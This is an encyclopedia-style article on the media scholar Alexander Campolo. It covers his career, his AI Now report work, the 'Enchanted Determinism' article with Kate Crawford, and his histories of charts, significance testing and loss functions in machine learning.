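# Alexander Campolo: career and writings on data, machine learning and AI ethics

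## Education, posts and collaborators

Alexander Campolo is a scholar of media, science and technology at Durham University in England. He writes about how people came to see and govern the world through data. His historical work covers twentieth-century charts and statistics, and his more recent work covers machine learning, the technique behind most current artificial intelligence. He came to the subject from comparative literature and media studies and holds no degree in computing. He wrote most of his work on AI with collaborators.

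Machine learning means building software by fitting a statistical model to data instead of writing out its rules. A programmer could write a spam filter's rules by hand, blocking any message with "free money" in the subject line or any message from a list of bad addresses, but spammers would soon get round them. With machine learning, the programmer collects thousands of messages that people have marked as spam or not spam, and runs a procedure that gives each word a numerical weight. The procedure compares the filter's predictions with the marks, adjusts the weights to reduce the errors, and repeats. When a new message arrives, the filter adds up the weights of its words and turns the total into a probability of spam. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, combines them using its own weights and passes the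 results on, so a single prediction can depend on millions or billions of weights. This makes individual predictions hard to explain, whereas a person can read the word weights in the simple filter and see why it blocked a message.

### Virginia and New York, 2009–2019

Campolo earned a BA in comparative literature from the University of Virginia in 2009 and an MA in media studies from The New School in New York in 2012. Shannon Mattern, a media scholar, advised him at The New School, which awarded his thesis its prize for the best master's thesis in media studies. These dates, and most of those below up to 2024, come from a CV he wrote around the start of that year.

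He then moved to the Department of Media, Culture, and Communication at New York University (NYU), with a doctoral fellowship from 2013. His early interest in data centred on finance. He had studied the stock ticker and the production of financial data around 1900, according to UC Irvine's *Alex Campolo*, a short biography on the archived site of a social computing centre that also gave him a fellowship. The biography also lists his interest in media archaeology, which studies old and often forgotten devices to understand how present ones came about, and in actor-network theory, which traces how people, instruments and documents together establish and sustain a fact or a technology. In 2015 he organized a symposium at NYU on cryptocurrencies, a subject related to his ticker research.

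Campolo received a doctorate from NYU in 2019. The dissertation, "Steering by Sight: Data, Visualization, and the Birth of an Informational Worldview", is about the history of data visualization and won the department's distinction award the following year. Campolo's advisers were Erica Robles-Anderson and Alexander Galloway, both media scholars at NYU, and Stephen J. Collier of the University of California, Berkeley.

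From 2017 to 2019, while finishing his dissertation, he worked as a research assistant at the AI Now Institute, which Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded at NYU in 2017 to study the social consequences of AI. His earliest listed publication on the subject, the *AI Now 2017 Report*, dates from this job. He continued his historical work during this time, as his talks from October 2018 show. He spoke in Montreal on the 10th about how researchers construct datasets, in St. Louis on the 13th to historians of technology about the computer scientist Allen Newell and the Xerox PARC laboratory, and at Berkeley on the 19th about "enchanted AI", a theme he and Crawford developed into an article two years later.

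### Chicago and Durham, from 2019

Campolo accepted his first postdoctoral post before finishing his PhD, according to The New School's *Alumni Alex Campolo has accepted a postdoc position*. He held the post at the University of Chicago's Stevanovich Institute on the Formation of Knowledge from 2019 to 2021. The institute opened in 2015 to bring together scholars from different fields who study how societies form knowledge and pass it on, from antiquity to the present, according to CHCI's *Stevanovich Institute on the Formation of Knowledge*, an entry in a directory of humanities centres. He taught graduate seminars there on "Seeing and Knowing" and "Classification as Worldmaking", and another on data in history and literature with Anastasia Klimchynskaya.

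In 2021 he joined Durham University as a postdoctoral research associate on "Algorithmic Societies: Ethical Life in the Machine Learning Age". The political geographer Louise Amoore leads the project, and the European Research Council funds it through an Advanced Grant, an award for established researchers. In a video introduced in the university's *Algorithmic Societies*, Amoore says one of the project's questions is how machine learning might change the way a society understands itself, its problems and its politics.

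The project was based in the Department of Geography. Research on machine learning fits there because political geographers study borders and security, and states now use biometrics and algorithms to run much of both. Amoore had written on all of these subjects before turning to neural networks. Campolo also organized five talks on machine learning and conceptual change at Durham's Institute of Advanced Study in early 2023, and taught undergraduates about data and politics in spring 2024.

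### The present post and the plan for "generativity"

Durham University's websites give different current jobs for Campolo. His central staff profile lists him as a postdoctoral research associate in Geography, with fellowships at the Institute of Advanced Study and the Institute for Medical Humanities. The Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life's page, *Alexander Campolo*, lists him as Assistant Professor (Research) at the centre and in the School of Modern Languages and Cultures. The centre's page is almost certainly the current one, since it puts the Algorithmic Societies post among his earlier jobs. The staff profile does include articles from 2025, but a university can add publications without updating the job title.

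The start date is less certain. The centre's *Call for fellows* advertised seven research fellowships at the same rank, with a deadline of 30 January 2026. Durham University's fuller advertisement, *Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life Fellows*, scheduled interviews for around 26 and 27 February, offered 36-month contracts, and asked each applicant for a research plan on one of four themes. One theme was generativity, Campolo's stated subject at the centre. If he was hired through this competition, he started in 2026 and his contract runs into 2029. The matching titles and themes suggest that he was, but he could have arrived by another route.

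The centre was one of three winners of a 2025 competition run by the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, as Durham University's *Durham to launch Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life* (2025) announced that April. It officially opened in October with £10 million for ten years, a very large sum for the humanities, according to Durham University's *International research centre launches to explore impact of AI and algorithms* (2025). Amoore is its director, and it has partners at the universities of York, Edinburgh, Amsterdam and Duke. Each partner leads on a theme, and Edinburgh's is decisions, including military targeting that combines human judgement with machine output.

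In its statement of purpose, *Human Life in the Age of Algorithms*, the Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life asks how people wish to live with algorithmic technologies, now that welfare, immigration and healthcare decisions draw on patterns that algorithms have learned from data. The tie to Modern Languages makes sense because the centre's associate director, Gerald Moore, teaches there as professor of French philosophy and digital studies, according to the centre's *Gerald Moore*.

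Campolo's plan takes "generativity" in two senses. The first is technical: a way of modelling that tries to estimate or represent how data are distributed. The spam filter helps here too. It estimates the probability of a label given a message, P(spam | message), and that is all it can do. A generative model of email would estimate P(message), the probability of any given string of words turning up at all. Anyone who has such an estimate can draw new messages from it that resemble the old ones. Language models usually break the probability of a text into steps:

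P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here each w is a word or a piece of one, and the model learns to predict each from those before it. Campolo asks how our ideas about language change once engineers treat it as this kind of sequence modelling problem. The question is historical as well as technical, because somebody had to decide that predicting the next word was a sensible task for a machine. He plans to start from the history of machine learning and work out how particular network designs, tasks and training objectives shape the outputs people encounter in politics or healthcare.

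In its second sense, generativity means a set of norms, or ideals for governing how people and things behave. The plan, so far only a paragraph long, is to ask how developers get a generative model to produce the behaviour they want. The Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life lists four methods: feeding people's judgements of a model's answers back into it, filtering its training data, working towards benchmarks (fixed tasks, datasets and scores for comparing models), and directing the model with a harness (the software around it that supplies instructions and tools). Campolo had already written about some of this, in a 2025 article of his own on benchmarks and another, with Katia Schwerzmann, on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their makers, their users or society intend. The new part seems to be the attempt to join the two senses, using the history of a modelling technique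 to help explain the norms people now build into it.

### In what sense a historian of science

Campolo can be called a historian of science, although his doctorate is in media studies and he has held posts in geography and modern languages. On a personal website from his postdoctoral years at Durham, he describes his field as the history of media, science and technology from the twentieth century onwards, and mentions a book in progress on the history of data visualization.

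The case for calling Campolo a historian of science rests on his subject and methods. His dissertation is about a scientific practice, making data visible, and he has done the kind of archival work common in the field. In 2017 he held a resident research fellowship at the library of the American Philosophical Society in Philadelphia, whose collections include the papers of the statistician John W. Tukey. In 2020 he gave a paper on Tukey's resistance to mechanizing statistical inference at the society's symposium on the use and misuse of data, whose programme is titled *Evidence*. He turned the paper into an article, published in 2021 in *Know*, the Chicago institute's journal. He has also published in the *Journal for the History of Knowledge*.

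Other evidence suggests otherwise. His 2020 article on the French mapmaker Jacques Bertin appeared in *Grey Room*, a journal of architecture, art and media. His later articles on AI have mostly appeared in social science journals such as *Big Data & Society* and *Economy and Society*, and several draw on recent computer science papers rather than archives. In early 2024 he listed memberships in the Society for the History of Technology, the Association of Internet Researchers and the Society for Cinema and Media Studies, but not the History of Science Society. "Historian of statistics and computing" would describe his older work more exactly, and "media scholar" fits his writing on current AI at least as well.

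Campolo also knows the French tradition that treats the history of science largely as a history of concepts well. In 2021 he organized a session on Georges Canguilhem and what counts as "normal" during a pandemic, and in 2022 he organized a colloquium on Gaston Bachelard. Both philosophers asked how scientific concepts form and change.

His two listed translations are both of work by French philosophers. In 2016 he translated Michel Foucault and Gilles Deleuze's general introduction to Nietzsche's complete works for *Nietzsche 13/13*, a seminar series at Columbia University. He later translated Patrice Maniglier's chapter on the idea of structure for *The Oxford Handbook of Modern French Philosophy*. Of these philosophers, Foucault seems to have influenced him most. Campolo's website says he researches how data technologies change the ways "we know and govern ourselves", and Foucault spent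 much of his career connecting knowledge and government.

### Collaborators

**Kate Crawford** co-led AI Now when Campolo worked there and was also a researcher at Microsoft. She and Campolo co-wrote the 2020 article "Enchanted Determinism". Her 2021 book *Atlas of AI*, about the minerals, labour and data that go into AI, reached a much wider public. She is now a research professor at the University of Southern California.

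**Meredith Whittaker**, the other founder of AI Now, was still working at Google when the 2017 report came out. Whittaker helped organize staff protests there, left in 2019, and in 2022 became president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging service Signal.

**Madelyn Sanfilippo**, the fourth author of the 2017 report, was then a postdoctoral researcher at NYU working on information law and policy. Sanfilippo later joined the information sciences faculty at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign.

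**Katia Schwerzmann** is a philosopher and media theorist who has worked at the Ruhr University Bochum in Germany. Schwerzmann and Campolo presented their ideas together at Yale Law School and in Oslo in the spring and early summer of 2023, then published a joint article that September and another in 2025. Schwerzmann is the only person with whom Campolo has written more than one two-author work.

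**Louise Amoore** has led both Durham projects that employed Campolo, as principal investigator of Algorithmic Societies and now as director of the Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life. Amoore's best-known book on machine learning is *Cloud Ethics* (2020), which is about how to hold AI systems to account by engaging with the conditions in which they operate, according to the centre's profile of Amoore. The book won a Royal Geographical Society book prize in 2023.

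Amoore and Campolo have written three articles with Benjamin Jacobsen and Ludovico Rella, and S. Bennett joined them for the third, in 2025. According to *Ludovico Rella*, a speaker's biography from the CCCB, a cultural centre in Barcelona, Rella joined the group after a doctorate on cross-border payments and blockchains. As of October 2023, the biography lists Rella as a postdoctoral researcher on Algorithmic Societies, studying the physical infrastructure of AI. The Durham group signs its articles in alphabetical order, so the order of names does not show who contributed which idea.

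## Policy reports and the article on enchanted determinism, 2017–2020

Campolo's published work on AI began with a policy report, the *AI Now 2017 Report*. In it, Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues (2017) surveyed recent research on AI's social effects, drew on experts from the AI Now Institute's symposium and workshop that year, and made ten recommendations. The title page lists Campolo first, but when the AI Now Institute (2017) announced the report that October, it listed Crawford and Whittaker first and described both as lead authors. The report presents the recommendations as the institute's views, so it is unclear which of them, if any, Campolo wrote.

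The survey covers four areas: labour and automation, bias and inclusion, rights and liberties, and ethics and governance. On labour, the authors thought that software that manages workers deserved more attention. Uber drivers, for example, had about 15 seconds to accept a ride and could not see the destination, so they could not avoid short, unprofitable trips. On rights, the authors wrote that researchers had no good way to check the risk scores that some American judges use in bail and sentencing. If judges lock up the people with high scores, nobody finds out which of them would have stayed out of trouble.

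The report's boldest recommendation is that core public agencies, such as those responsible for criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education, stop using black box systems. A black box system is one whose workings cannot be inspected or explained by the people it affects or those overseeing it. The report includes any model that an agency uses without review or validation, whether licensed from a vendor or built in-house. By this definition, even a ten-line formula can be a black box if the vendor keeps it secret, and a neural network might not be one if outsiders have tested it thoroughly. The recommendation rests on due process, because people cannot contest a decision without knowing its basis. At a minimum, the report recommends opening such systems to public auditing, testing and review.

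The AI Now Institute put the demand more urgently in its announcement, telling agencies to stop immediately. It cited a tool for predicting reoffending that ProPublica journalists had found to be biased against African Americans, and a hospital system for sorting pneumonia patients that missed a major risk factor. Whittaker said the halt should last until there were methods for ensuring basic safety and fairness.

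Neither the United States nor the European Union had adopted such a halt by 2026, but both had moved closer to the report's minimum. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets documentation and oversight requirements for high-risk uses, but HASTAC's *On Tools and Ploughshares*, a review of part of Crawford's later book, points out that it makes exceptions for border security and law enforcement. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it and to stop using systems that fall short, but it let them grant waivers.

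Campolo and colleagues also recommended that companies run trials before releasing a system, to check that it would not amplify biases and errors, and publish their methods and results. They wanted ethical codes for the AI field to come with oversight. They welcomed the codes that several professional bodies and institutes were writing at the time, but complained that these relied on voluntary adoption by companies and that nobody tracked whether companies adopted them.

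Campolo was not an author of the next report, the *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018), which credits him and Gretchen Krueger with research assistance. Whittaker and colleagues blame part of the "black box effect" on trade secrecy law, which obstructs audits of software that companies sell to governments. They ask vendors to waive trade secrecy claims.

### The argument of "Enchanted Determinism"

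Even the people who build deep learning systems often cannot explain why the systems work so well, and a waiver would not remove this kind of opacity. *Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020) is about how people talk about this gap in understanding and what effects that talk has.

The article on enchanted determinism starts in 1961, when the computer scientist John McCarthy told an audience at MIT that the differences between human and machine tasks were illusory and that some tasks would just take longer to formalize. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus replied that researchers like McCarthy should run the same risk as alchemists, who stayed obscure until they succeeded. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, expanded the comparison into a 1965 report, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence". He argued that an early success can always justify more research, however weak the ideas behind it.

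Dreyfus meant this as an attack, but by the late 2010s AI researchers were using similar language about their own field. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, called the success of deep learning "still a kind of magic". François Chollet of Google complained of "folklore and magic spells", and Ali Rahimi, also of Google, spoke of alchemy.

Campolo and Crawford explain why this matters using the German sociologist Max Weber's idea of "disenchantment", the modern belief that no mysterious forces are at work and that people can in principle master everything by calculation. A tram passenger, for example, does not need to know how the tram works, as long as some engineer does.

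Deep learning partly fits this picture, since it extends calculation to new parts of life, such as hiring and bail. But it also departs from it, because even the engineer cannot fully explain the result. Campolo and Crawford call the resulting discourse "enchanted determinism". It presents deep learning as magical and beyond present science, yet able to detect people's identities, emotions and character with great accuracy. The determinism has practical effects when institutions impose the predictions on people who have no say in them.

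The article's argument about responsibility is roughly that high accuracy gives an institution a reason to use a system. Because the system is mysterious, nobody can give reasons for a particular prediction, so the person it affects has little to dispute. If the prediction does harm, the makers can say that they could not have known. They therefore gain power from the system's accuracy while its mystery protects them from having to answer for that power.

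Campolo and Crawford say that enchanted determinism operates when systems succeed, at least by the narrow criteria their engineers chose. This differs from the usual complaint about AI hype, which is that companies exaggerate what their products can do.

### AlphaGo and the panda

The first case is AlphaGo, a program by Google's subsidiary DeepMind that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Campolo and Crawford date the match to 2015, but it took place in March 2016, according to the news reports they cite. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game astonished the experts. A *Wired* reporter called it beautiful and wrote of machines having "moments of genius", and Lee said he was speechless.

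Campolo and Crawford answer that the program was only doing mathematical optimization on a huge scale. They get a detail wrong when they describe this as analyzing every possible move. Go has far too many possible continuations for that, and AlphaGo used neural networks to pick out the few worth examining. Their contrast between optimization and beauty is also weaker than it looks, because a move can come from optimization and still be beautiful. The case shows experts and journalists talking in the way the article describes, but it cannot show anyone escaping responsibility, since nobody was harmed.

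Their next example is a photograph of a panda. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy added a faint pattern to it, too weak for a person to notice, and an image recognition system then labelled it a gibbon with high confidence. The trick works because tiny changes add up. Suppose a model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and sums the results into a score for "gibbon". An attacker changes every value by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The score then rises by

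ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so the sum can be large even when ε is tiny. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that deep networks, though more complicated, behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

The panda example is good evidence that a model can label ordinary images correctly without understanding them. It fits Campolo and Crawford's thesis less well, because their thesis is about success and the example is a failure.

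### Faces and sexual orientation

The third case matters most because the system makes predictions about people. In 2018, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University published a study in which they claimed that neural networks could detect sexual orientation from photographs better than humans. They used 35,326 images from an American dating website, according to *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, an essay by critics of the study. Online workers cleaned the data and removed everyone who was not white. The study treated gender as binary and left out bisexual people.

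A ready-made face recognition network turned each face into 4,096 numbers. A much simpler model, similar to the spam filter described earlier, then used those numbers to estimate the probability that the person was gay. The headline accuracy was 81% for men and 71% for women, compared with 61% and 54% for human judges.

Campolo and Crawford write that the model correctly identified sexuality 81% of the time. This is a natural but slightly inaccurate reading of the figure, which is the chance that, given one gay man and one straight man, the model gives the gay man the higher score. Guessing would get 50%. In *Author Note*, a reply to critics last updated in March 2022, Kosinski and Wang illustrate the difference with their best model, which used five photographs of each man and reached 91%. In their example, a model that good scores 1,000 men, 70 of whom are gay. Of the 100 men with the highest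 scores, 47 are gay, compared with about seven in a random selection, but the other 53 are straight.

Wang and Kosinski suggested that faces hold more information about sexual orientation "than can be perceived or interpreted by the human ...", and said their results were consistent with prenatal hormone theory, the idea that hormones in the womb influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. Campolo and Crawford object that consistency with a theory cannot replace evidence of a mechanism. They also point out that Wang and Kosinski call the theory widely accepted, although one of the papers they cite repeatedly concludes that there is no clear evidence of any specific determinant of homosexuality. Campolo and Crawford add that outperforming a group of online workers reveals little about what humans can do and does not address whether anyone should judge sexuality from faces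 at all.

Later studies mostly confirmed that the prediction works and cast doubt on the explanation. Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, tested the idea on 20,910 new photographs from dating websites, using a neural network, a model based only on the shape of the face, and a model given only heavily blurred images. The Register (2019) reported the results for the blurred images.

| Who or what judged the photographs | Men | Women |
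|---|---|---|
| Wang and Kosinski's model, one photograph | 81% | 71% |
| Their human judges | 61% | 54% |
| Leuner's neural network | 68% | 77% |
| Leuner's face-shape model | 62% | 72% |
| Leuner's model on blurred images | 63% | 72% |

Blurred images worked as well as face shape for classification, although blurring leaves little more than the main colours of the face and its surroundings. Women were also easier to classify than men, the reverse of the original result, which makes it less likely that the two studies measured the same fixed property of faces. However, the models in *A Replication Study* still worked after controls for facial hair and glasses, and they did not label people differently when those people altered their appearance to fit gay or straight stereotypes.

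In *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), Dawei Wang masked the photographs until only a thin border of background remained, and a model still predicted sexual orientation better than chance. So did a model given only the brightness of each of the three colour channels. Gay men had uploaded brighter pictures than straight men, and gay users were more likely to wear glasses in theirs. These findings can be explained without any signal in facial bone structure.

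Kosinski and Wang count both studies as successful replications. In response to the objection about grooming, they say that the outline of the face alone gave over 70% accuracy for men and over 60% for women, and that their network had learned to recognize the same person across different pictures, which favours fixed features. They add that style and lighting would pose much the same threat to privacy, since people make many such choices without thinking. That last point seems right, but it defends the warning about privacy and doesn't support the suggestion about faces and hormones.

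A more serious allegation appears in *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog that relays an anonymous reanalysis of the data the Stanford authors shared. After reshuffling the data and repeating the selection procedure, the reanalysts got scores below 57%, barely better than guessing. Gelman did not check their work. The allegation needs an independent check, because accidentally separating the faces from their labels during the reshuffling would also produce scores this low. Leuner's results, from different photographs, make it likely that there was some effect.

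### Does the mystery protect anyone?

The quotations in Campolo and Crawford's article show that people talk about deep learning as magic, but not that such talk makes anyone less accountable. The article includes the excuse Campolo and Crawford have in mind, "how could we have known?", but they attribute it to nobody and name no court or regulator that accepted it. Some of the quotations count against this claim, since Chollet and Rahimi were complaining about the lack of rigour. A company that admits it does not understand its product might also attract more blame for selling it.

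Trade secrecy is a less striking explanation, but it has better evidence. In the 2017 report, Campolo and colleagues cite the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, who documented courts using trade secret law in ways that kept criminal defendants from asserting their rights at trial. This could happen without anyone believing that the software was magical. The enchantment thesis is still plausible, because a caseworker who believes that a program can detect what humans cannot will be slow to overrule it. Researchers could test the thesis by describing the same harmful error to two groups of mock jurors and telling only one group that the software is beyond human understanding. They could then compare how much each group blames the maker.

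Interpretability research tries to explain what goes on inside models, for instance by finding which parts of an image most influenced a classification. Campolo and Crawford admire this work but doubt that it will be enough to clear up the mystery described in the article. The features that matter most mathematically may mean nothing to a person, and explanations often come after the harm has been done. Researchers also disagree about what counts as an explanation, and one that satisfies an engineer may be useless to someone who has been refused bail.

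The field has since made progress. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's Claude models named the capital of the state containing Dallas. Internal features for Texas became active first and then helped produce "Austin". But the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and as of late 2026 nobody can fully explain why a large model gives the answers it does. So the doubts have held up fairly well. The faces study is a partial counterexample, because Leuner and Dawei Wang explained much of its result by blurring and cropping photographs, without needing to understand the network.

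In the article, Campolo and Crawford write that we are not facing "a sublime form of superhuman intelligence", only complex statistical modelling with very detailed data. This claim has aged badly. Retraction Watch reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts that month by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with AI, followed in November. One can still call the systems statistical models, but we can no longer infer much from that about what they can do.

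The argument about responsibility still holds, because it never depended on the systems being weak. If people stop asking for reasons when a system succeeds, as the argument claims, more capable systems make the problem worse. Mathematics is also an unusually safe field for a system that no one understands to succeed in. A proof includes its reasons, and a reader or a proof-checking program can check them line by line without trusting whatever produced it. A prediction that a defendant will reoffend doesn't come with reasons that can be checked this way.

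### *Atlas of AI* and its reviewers

Crawford used the phrase "enchanted determinism" again in the final chapter of *Atlas of AI*, for the belief that AI systems lie beyond the known world yet find patterns that apply "with predictive certainty to everyday life". In *Neither Artificial nor Intelligent*, a review of the book, the media scholars Jansen and Pooley say that Crawford acknowledges Campolo's help with developing the concept and with the chapter on affect. They endorse the concept, stressing that this belief places AI beyond criticism from both utopians and pessimists. They end with Weber's "iron cage", his image for a society trapped by its own calculation, which Campolo and Crawford had also used.

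The HASTAC reviewer, a doctoral student, also accepts the diagnosis of enchanted determinism, describing it as "a kind of mystifying black box". But the student argues that Crawford calls for people to refuse AI collectively without offering much strategy for doing so, and that she is too quick to dismiss the possibility of using AI for better purposes. Neither reviewer asks whether talk of magic affects accountability in the way Campolo and Crawford say it does.

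## Histories of data visualization, statistical error and benchmarks

Campolo and Crawford based their 2020 article on what people say about deep learning. In his solo work, Campolo mostly studies the history of charts, statistical tests and scoring systems, and how people came to trust them. The last two articles in this group extend this history to machine learning.

### Seeing the world as data

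Campolo's 2019 dissertation on data visualization, "Steering by Sight", argues roughly that charts helped create what its subtitle calls an "informational worldview", in which people take the world to consist of data that they can display and act on. "Steering" probably alludes to cybernetics, the postwar science of control and feedback, whose name comes from the Greek word for a steersman. In 2021 he gave a talk to visualization researchers at MIT called "How We Came to See the World as Data".

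The dissertation's cases probably included the mapmaker Jacques Bertin and the statistician John Tukey. Campolo lists a 2017 talk on Bertin, and that year he held a fellowship at the library that has Tukey's papers. His planned book covers the same history, and his articles on Bertin and Tukey give the best idea of his approach. This history is only indirectly connected to present AI, because a chart relies on a person to find patterns in the data, while a machine learning model finds them without one. A history of charts can help explain why people accept data as a stand-in for the world, but not how models work.

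*Signs and Sight* (Campolo, 2020) starts from the preface to *The Savage Mind*, in which the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss thanked Bertin for drawing some of the book's diagrams in his laboratory. Lévi-Strauss was the leading figure in structuralism, the view that parts of a culture, like words in a language, get their meaning from their relations to one another. One of the diagrams shows the marriage rules of the Aranda people of central Australia. In the best-known version of these rules, everyone belongs to one of eight groups, which determines whom they may marry and which group their children join. The diagram shows only the relations between groups, not individual people. Campolo argues that structuralism would be hard to imagine without such diagrams.

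Bertin later set out his own system in *Semiology of Graphics* (1967). He broke graphics down into a few visual variables, the properties of a mark that a designer can change: position, size, shape, orientation, colour, texture and lightness. Each suits a different kind of information. Suppose a map uses circles to show each town's population and main industry. Size works for population because readers can immediately see which circle is bigger. Colour works for industry because green doesn't look like a larger amount than red. If the designer swaps the two, readers have to keep checking the key. According to Hypergeo, an online encyclopedia of geography, people have often compared this system to linguistics because Bertin stressed the relations between symbols.

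The acknowledgement proves that Bertin's laboratory drew the diagrams, but not that they influenced the theory. Lévi-Strauss had already filled a 1949 book on kinship with diagrams, including some of the Aranda system. Bertin may have made structuralism clearer and more persuasive without changing what it claimed. The article is still a useful precedent for Campolo's planned work on language models, because in both cases he suspects that a technique for handling signs affects theories about signs.

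*Flattening the Curve* (Campolo, 2020), a shorter essay, makes a stronger case that charts change behaviour. It examines charts from the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. The *Financial Times* plotted each country's cases against the days since its hundredth case, so readers could compare outbreaks that had begun weeks apart. It used a logarithmic scale, on which steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. Researchers at Imperial College London plotted projected cases under different policies against the number of critical care beds, and many people credited them with changing the British government's mind about herd immunity.

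Campolo points out that the flattened curve showed a future that people were supposed to bring about by staying at home, which makes it a norm rather than a record. He also warns that as simulations spread, people forget the assumptions behind them and start to read the simulations as observations. In one scenario from an Oxford University model, 68% of the British population had already caught the virus by late March. The warning was a good one, because the Office for National Statistics estimated in May that only about 7% of people in England had antibodies.

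### Tukey and the 5% rule

Tukey also promoted charts, but he saw them as a way for researchers to avoid depending on fixed rules. The rule he disliked most was the significance test, which became standard in psychology and many other sciences after the Second World War. In this test, a researcher assumes that a treatment has no effect, calculates the probability that chance alone would produce results at least as extreme as those observed, and calls the results significant if that probability is below 5%.

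*How Not to How Not to Analyze Data*, a listener's notes on the talk behind Campolo's 2021 article "Thinking, Judging, Noticing, Feeling", outlines the argument. Tukey complained that significance tests sanctify results, force them into a yes or a no, and crowd out other tools. He attacked the "fetish of objectivity", the belief that each body of data has one correct analysis. Campolo draws on the historian Theodore Porter to explain why the tests spread anyway. The behavioural sciences had to train newcomers and answer outside critics, and a fixed procedure helps with both. Tukey was a member of the scientific elite and did not have these problems.

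Tukey's alternative was exploratory data analysis, which means looking at data in many ways, mostly through graphs, before settling on a question. Suppose ten people try a sleeping pill. Five sleep about an hour longer than usual and five about an hour less. The average change is close to zero, so a test of the average finds no significant effect. But a researcher who plots the ten changes as dots on a line will see two clusters and wonder what distinguishes the two groups. Perhaps the second group took the pill with coffee. The plot can't show whether that is the reason, but the researcher can test the idea on new people.

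The contrast between exploring and testing is less sharp than it looks. Gelman (2025) argues in *“Exploratory data analysis” and “confirmatory data analysis” are the same thing* that both graphs and significance tests are ways of checking a model. Two clusters in a graph, for example, are surprising only to someone who expected one. Hoaglin (2003) points out in *John W. Tukey and Data Analysis* that Tukey also made key contributions to formal statistics, including the analysis of variance and regression.

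Campolo sees the weakness in Tukey's position, which is that good judgement is hard to teach and harder to check. It therefore produces little agreement among people who don't already trust one another, whereas a mechanical test doesn't require that trust. The article can't show whether Tukey's objections apply to AI, because machine learning researchers mostly ask whether a model predicts well on new data, which a 5% threshold doesn't measure. But they also had to convince sceptics, and did so with a mechanical procedure.

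### Error, from the stars to neural networks

*Loss* (Campolo, 2025) compares two ideas of error. For the older one, Campolo relies largely on historians of statistics such as Porter and Stephen Stigler, and for the newer one on papers and books by computer scientists. In a companion piece, *Why We Should Take Errors Seriously in the Age of AI* (Campolo, 2026), he explains that his technical sources discussed error everywhere, but mainly as a quantity to minimize, and he wanted to know what else it had meant.

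The older idea of error comes from astronomy. Astronomers who measured a star's position several times got different answers, and for a long time they chose the one they trusted most. From the late sixteenth century, more of them took the average, since errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out. Around 1800 Adrien-Marie Legendre proposed choosing the values that minimize the sum of the squared errors. Carl Friedrich Gauss and Pierre-Simon Laplace connected this method to the bell curve, in which small errors are common and large ones rare.

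The Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet then found the same curve in measurements of human bodies and in crime figures. He therefore treated the average person as something real, like the true position of a star, and everyone else as a deviation from it. Campolo, following Porter and the philosopher Ian Hacking, says this made the average a standard for judging people. Scientists later abandoned the supposed law of error because they found other distributions and came to see differences between people as real variation.

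The newer idea of error comes from work on machines. In the late 1940s John von Neumann started lecturing on how to build a reliable network from parts that sometimes fail, for instance by sending each message along many lines at once. Frank Rosenblatt, who introduced an early neural network called the perceptron in 1958, took up the problem and redefined error as the difference between a network's response and the "desired" response. Campolo traces the word "desired" to behaviourist psychology.

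A loss function turns that difference into a number. Suppose a model predicts taxi fares by multiplying distance by a single weight, w, and has three past trips to learn from. The table shows its predictions and squared errors at two values of w.

| Trip | Actual fare | Prediction, w = 2 | Squared error | Prediction, w = 3 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | £3 | £2 | 1 | £3 | 0 |
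| 2 km | £5 | £4 | 1 | £6 | 1 |
| 3 km | £10 | £6 | 16 | £9 | 1 |
| Average (the loss) | | | 6 | | 0.67 |

Squaring makes the one bad prediction at w = 2 count far more than the two small misses. To improve, the training procedure works out how the loss changes as w changes. Written out, the loss is

L(w) = [(w − 3)² + (2w − 5)² + (3w − 10)²] / 3

At w = 2 its slope is −10, so raising w lowers the loss. The procedure multiplies the slope by a small step size, say 0.1, and moves w downhill by that amount, from 2 to 3. It then repeats the calculation at w = 3, and the next step is much smaller.

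A neural network has too many weights for anyone to do this by hand, and most of them affect the output only through later layers. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in 1986 that backpropagation could handle this. It starts from the errors at the last layer and works backwards, calculating how much each earlier weight contributed. The researchers could not prove it would find the best weights, but in simulations it worked on a wide range of tasks.

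Vladimir Vapnik, a statistician who moved from Moscow to Bell Labs, used loss functions to define the tasks themselves. Squared error suits tasks that predict a quantity, such as a fare. For estimating probabilities, Vapnik used the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, and language models train on the same formula. A model's loss is 0.69 if it gives the correct next word a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the probability is only 0.01.

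The squared errors in the table are calculated the same way as Legendre's, but Campolo's history traces a change in how error is used. Astronomers used it to estimate an unknown true value from measurements, while a model's trainer already has the right answers, or has decided what will count as right, and adjusts the model until it gives them. Campolo describes this as a move from a politics of normal types, in which people argued over who was normal, to a "politics of tasks", in which they should ask who chose the task and the desired output.

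The contrast between Legendre and Vapnik is slightly oversimplified. Legendre also fitted equations to known observations, and the fares in the table are measurements that someone could have recorded incorrectly. Vapnik cared about errors on new cases, where the right answers are unknown. Campolo acknowledges the continuity and says that such a long comparison leaves little room for what engineers do when they tinker with loss functions.

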